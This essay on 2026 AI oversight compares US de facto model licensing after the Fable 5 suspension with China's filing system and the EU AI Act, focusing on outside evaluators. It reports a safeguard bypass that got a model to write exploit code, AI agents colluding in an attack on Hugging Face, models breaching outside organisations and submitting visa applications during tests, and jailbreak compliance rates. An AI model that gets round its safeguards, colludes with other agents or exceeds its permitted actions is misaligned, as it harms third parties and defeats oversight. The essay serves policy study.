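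Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. It released Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the general public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to get round Fable's safeguards, and none of them found a method that worked broadly.

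Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models, then found a narrower one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After the government learned of their report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

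| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for foreign nationals' access; Anthropic suspends both models |
| 26 June | Commerce lets listed US organisations use Mythos 5; OpenAI starts a limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both Anthropic models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public; Mythos 5 stays restricted |
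| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. He did not use the June order. His letter was an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company privately that it needs an export licence. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even inside the United States, so the letter could cover a French engineer in San Francisco.

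It is unclear whether the law extends this far. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes that the government treated access to a model like a transfer of controlled technical knowledge, a reading that lawyers still debate. The publication's earlier *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* considers the legal instrument more important than the dispute over the model. Anthropic complied, which left the legal question open. A lawsuit would have been difficult anyway, because the 2018 Act exempts such decisions from the statute under which companies usually challenge federal agencies.

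The letter also went through fewer checks inside the government than an ordinary export licence. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but they did not have to approve this letter, which made a model unavailable to its users worldwide.

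### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Kessler told the committee that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed senior official instead stressed the company's "recklessness" in responding to officials' concerns. The administration said that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to reach Mythos's full hacking abilities through Fable.

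Anthropic disputes this, saying that every model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. A person close to the company told Fox Business that officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes, without giving details, and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

Later evidence favours Anthropic on the severity of the flaw, but it comes from the company itself. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the researchers did think that of the old safeguards, the technical case for an emergency shutdown was weak. The complaint about recklessness is harder to assess. A regulator can reasonably stop a company that will not answer urgent questions about a dangerous product, but no published rule specified whom Anthropic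 had to answer or how quickly.

The government lifted the controls after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, report that Lutnick's letter cited the company's pledge to address security risks and its agreement to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) adds that the department had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. Neither phrase specifies how strong another developer's safeguards must be.

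Lutnick said publicly that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Approving individual models is the function of a licensing authority.

### GPT-5.6 and de facto licensing

OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 without a comparable order. In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, the company said it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request and had told officials which partners were taking part. It added that this should not become the long-term default.

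Quartz (2026) reports that about 20 partners had access while CAISI evaluated the model and OpenAI's technical staff travelled to Washington to answer questions. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, described a "collaborative back and forth" that involved Lutnick, the Treasury secretary and the national cyber director. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, after the administration approved it.

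In his June essay in Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball read the executive order as an involuntary approval system presented as voluntary. The case of GPT-5.6 fits the definition of de facto licensing, since the developer waited for consent that no statute required. The government still calls the system voluntary, but Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's path, which comes close to conceding Ball's point. Law firms had also noticed the gap between form and effect. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the order "voluntary in form".

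Ball expected officials to use this power to refuse every general release until they had a safety standard, but within about two weeks they had approved both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 without publishing one. That was better for the companies than he feared, but it is little help to auditors, who need a written standard to check a model against. The approvals depended instead on reassuring three senior officials in a private meeting.

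Developers have a strong commercial reason to accept such requests. Ball notes that a company recoups much of a model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. If that period lasts six months, the 18 days between the two Commerce letters took up a tenth of it. A lawsuit over export law could easily have outlasted the whole period.

### What outside evaluators could still see

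Independent researchers lost access to Fable 5 in the suspension, along with everyone else. The suspension would also have applied to the UK AI Security Institute, which had helped test the safeguards, because nearly all its staff are presumably foreign nationals. Anthropic's statements do not mention a licence for the institute. The partial release on 26 June covered organisations on an official list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, so the government was deciding who could study Mythos 5.

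At least one private evaluator still had access to a model during its official review. In June, METR published a post estimating the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, could complete. The public could not yet use the model, so a researcher without ties to OpenAI could not have checked METR's result.

The Fable dispute also led to some outside scrutiny. Anthropic opened a programme for security researchers to report ways around Fable's safeguards, and began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating them. The scale would score a technique on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily an attacker can use it and how easily others can discover it. With an agreed scale, outsiders could argue that a finding was minor or serious in terms officials recognised. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier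 access, staff and computing power, but made no similar promise of computing power to private auditors.

Users lost access to a product for more than two weeks because of Amazon's report, so developers might want future contracts to restrict whom outside testers may tell about their findings. Nobody has shown that any developer has tightened its contracts in this way, but it would be worth comparing contracts from before and after June 2026.

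### What CAISI did

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. CAISI had agreements with five leading developers, who often supplied versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. Most private evaluators did not get such versions.

CAISI's part in the June decision is less clear. When the committee asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis of Fable, he pointed to CAISI. His answer is hard to reconcile with the stop-work order Ball described, unless a few people kept working or the order ended in time. If CAISI did little before 12 June, officials based the suspension mainly on an outside report.

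The office, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), also uses private help. In October it gained a chemistry test developed with the company Scale AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the test has 600 questions, which its makers withhold from developers to keep them out of training data. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test, and they often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose but answered it anyway.

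This is a modest example of a government creating work for private testers. It also raises a question about Scale's independence, because Meta, which develops models, bought 49% of the company in 2025. A licensing authority that relied on such tests would want someone without that connection to check the questions.

### Who found the problems of 2026

None of the best-documented problems of the summer came to light through an official approval process.

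| Problem | First known report | Who investigated |
|---|---|---|
| A way round Fable 5's safeguards | Amazon researchers | Anthropic, Amazon and US officials |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data | Hugging Face, on 16 July | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation |
| Breaches of outside organisations by Anthropic's models during testing | Anthropic, on 30 July | Anthropic |

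Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out. In August, OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports on the attack. METR concluded that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Outsiders could hardly have made that count without OpenAI's internal records. The investigation shows that outside experts can contribute but depend heavily on the developer's cooperation.

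The first breach by Anthropic's models occurred in April, and the public learned of the breaches more than three months later. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action after the OpenAI attack. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

In another case, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August, according to a New York Times report summarised in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Officials told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems. It is not public whether the State Department or Anthropic noticed the applications first.

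These cases are a biased sample, because the public hears about problems that official tests failed to stop but rarely about flaws that government testers find and companies fix before release. The record shows that outsiders find some flaws that CAISI's work had not revealed, but it does not show that they are better than CAISI at finding flaws.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents caused these breaches during internal testing, so approval at release would have come too late to prevent them. An auditor working inside the company might have noticed that the test environments were insecure. This supports Ball's preference for examining companies rather than models, and Smith's argument that any licence should cover training as well as deployment.

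Congress may become a further check. Lau and colleagues report that a new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety, with more than two dozen members, plans to use its industry and intelligence contacts to assess the causes of incidents. Democrats have also signalled that they will investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A committee with subpoena power could obtain records that METR has to request.

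### The accord and the embedded evaluators

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding". A company that dismissed its auditor would violate the accord but not the law, and neither the government nor a customer could force it to hire another.

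Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and gave it 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to recommend how the government should oversee AI. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that Clayton said its first meeting had set out "a protocol and path" for implementing the accord. The force has committees on incident reporting and response, on critical infrastructure, and on law enforcement and accountability, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, but none has auditing in its name.

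Clayton is more definite about incidents. He told an interviewer that the public wants the government to be "the cop on the beat", and the force is considering mandatory incident reporting. That would help auditors if they could read the reports. If the government kept the reports to itself, as it does with the testing framework, officials would learn of more incidents but METR and the state attorneys general would not.

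On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for third-party evaluators to be embedded in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could watch a training run or an internal test as it happened, which nobody outside the companies was doing in July. These commitments are weaker if the company selects the evaluator, decides which meetings it may attend and can end the arrangement after an unwelcome finding, and no statute yet gives evaluators a right to stay.

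### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China, but not systems that a company or university develops without offering them to the public. A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment and an official filing. Companies treat the filing as approval and generally wait for the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, to add a service to its public list.

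The company starts by assessing the service. A technical document from 2024, which a national standard has since followed, sets out 31 risks and several numerical tests. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The risks begin with breaches of "core socialist values" and include discrimination and invasion of privacy, while catastrophic misuse gets much less attention.

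A provincial office of the regulator reviews the application and tests the service, then passes the case to the national regulator for a final decision. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that officials put large batches of questions to companies' models, many on politically sensitive subjects. Applicants had to guess what officials wanted, even though the test thresholds were published. An employee of one company said that its model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, and that the company had asked its peers what to change.

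Provincial offices make the final decision on apps that only draw on a model that has already completed the national filing. The makers of these apps can register them with the province. This resembles American nuclear licensing, which federal and state officials also share. But provincial offices carry out national policy and cannot adopt a stricter AI law of their own the way Illinois did. They may also be lenient with local companies that their provincial leaders want to succeed, as American state bank examiners were with local banks.

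The national regulator had listed 346 services by the end of March 2025, up from 302 three months earlier, and the list has grown since. The regulator added 238 services in 2024, or nearly one every working day. At that rate, officials can run standard tests but would struggle to examine each company as deeply as even a limited frontier audit would.

A company can do the security assessment itself or hire an outside firm. This creates some demand for private testers, but a hired firm helps its client pass and does not have to publish its findings. Some prominent testers, such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, belong to the state. Outside the filing system, Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, publishes assessments of frontier risks in Chinese and foreign models, but it has no official power to demand access.

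China's experience counts against Howard's prediction that safety approval would push developers towards private models. Chinese developers have published the weights of many of their best models under the filing system, which licenses public services but does not require the same approval to release weights for download. Outsiders can therefore test these models without permission from the company or the regulator. In September 2025, CAISI reported that the most secure DeepSeek model it tested complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested.

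CAISI works for a rival government, so readers may want other tests before they rely on its comparison. They can run those tests themselves because the weights are public. Requiring a licence to release weights, as some American supporters of licensing want, would remove this opportunity.

### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act does not require permission to release a general-purpose model. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met, or will meet, a training threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The AI Act then presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and its developer has to evaluate it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

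Only the Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce these duties on models. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, impose fines, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers resemble the power to revoke a licence, but developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

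The Act lets the Commission appoint outside experts, who must be independent of AI providers, to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Commission can require access to the model through an interface or, if it needs more, access to the source code. Developers can be fined for refusing, so the experts do not depend on their goodwill. But the Commission decides when an evaluation takes place, so an expert who suspects that a company is hiding something cannot start one.

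A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union, and the alert can lead to an evaluation. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer. If several universities reported that a new model gave unusually good help with toxins, for example, the panel could use their findings as the basis for a formal alert. American researchers have no comparable way to do this.

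### A rule on external evaluators, with exceptions

Developers can show how they meet the duties for systemic-risk models by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A developer that does not sign still has to obey the Act, but can propose another way of complying.

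Signatories must have qualified independent external evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, as well as doing their own tests. They can skip the external tests if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if they fail to find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 working days. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

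The first exception saves money on minor updates, but its value depends on who decides whether two models are similar. A developer could describe a new model as a small improvement on an old one, as Boeing described MCAS. The second exception allows for the shortage of auditors, but it also weakens the demand that might produce more of them. If a signatory advertises for an evaluator a month before launch and nobody suitable is free, it can proceed without one. An auditing firm would have more reason to hire biologists if the developer had to wait for them. The developer must explain to the AI Office why it used no external evaluator, so the office could at least notice if this became routine.

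The Code also protects researchers after a model's release. Signatories promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against anyone who tests in good faith and follows the disclosure rules. These commitments are close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, and they did not require a licence. Their reach depends on how many evaluators a company accepts as adequate.

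### What national authorities keep

National authorities in the EU cannot enforce the rules for general-purpose models, even against a developer based in their own country, but they can ask the Commission to use its powers. If they are investigating a high-risk system, such as hiring software, and cannot get the information they need about the model inside it, they can ask the AI Office for it. The Office must provide what it considers relevant within 30 days. National authorities can also call on experts from the scientific panel, though they may have to pay a fee.

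Most of their own work under the Act concerns AI systems and how people use them. An amendment in force since July postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so they have less to enforce until then. This division resembles the one Fiefia suggested for American states, except that EU countries have little freedom to add stricter rules on the same subjects.

General laws give national regulators more power. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about a month. The authority also acted against DeepSeek in January 2025. The AI Act leaves these powers in place, so a national regulator can still challenge a frontier developer if it finds a breach of privacy law, much as American attorneys general use consumer protection law.

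### The five channels compared

The three systems affect outside scrutiny in different ways.

| Channel | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Executive can block access to a model; states keep their laws | National regulator decides; provinces screen and register | Commission alone enforces model rules; general national laws survive |
| Information | Testing framework secret | List of services public; assessments confidential | AI Office receives reports; the Code promises evaluators access |
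| Demand and funding | Federal approval needs no private audit | Outside assessment optional | The Code requires external evaluators, with exceptions |
| Liability | No statutory defence from approval | Providers remain responsible for content | No general defence from compliance |
| Skilled staff | CAISI uses private and developers' staff | Provincial offices and state institutes test | Commission and countries can use panel experts |

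The clearest observed result for legal power and liability is that de facto approval did not stop local enforcement. The eight state lawsuits against OpenAI came in October, three months after the administration approved GPT-5.6, although no court has yet decided whether the approval affects the claims. EU countries must apply new product liability rules, which cover software, from 9 December 2026. Under these rules, if a claimant proves a breach of mandatory safety requirements, courts presume the product was defective. A finding by the Commission could therefore make a private lawsuit easier, but there are no cases yet.

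The evidence on outsiders' access to information is mixed. The American government has kept its testing framework secret, and it closed Fable 5 to independent researchers for 18 days. Chinese filings are confidential, but foreign testers can still examine Chinese models because their weights are published. The secrecy plausibly makes American auditors' work worse, but this is an inference. Nobody has compared their findings with the official tests, and the secrecy would make such a comparison difficult.

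There is no sign yet that approval has reduced demand for private evaluators. METR worked on GPT-5.6 during the official review, and OpenAI gave outside investigators access after the July attack. But the attack gave OpenAI a strong reason to grant that access, so its decision is poor evidence about the effects of approval. China's filing system began only nine months after ChatGPT appeared, so there was hardly any earlier market for testing to compare with the present one.

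The European rules should increase demand for outside evaluators, but by December 2026 the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months. The leading developers also used outside testers before they signed the Code. A fall in how often signatories claim that they could find no qualified evaluator would be better evidence, and would mean that the Code is probably helping to build a profession.

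Competition for staff is the least visible effect. CAISI relied on OpenAI's engineers to answer its questions about GPT-5.6, and Anthropic has promised to place technical staff alongside government evaluators. With this help, CAISI needs to recruit fewer people from METR or Scale, but the company being evaluated helps to explain its own results. The European panel instead shares a few independent experts among many authorities. Its members work part-time, and if an evaluation occupied several of them for three months, fewer people would be free to work as external evaluators under the Code.
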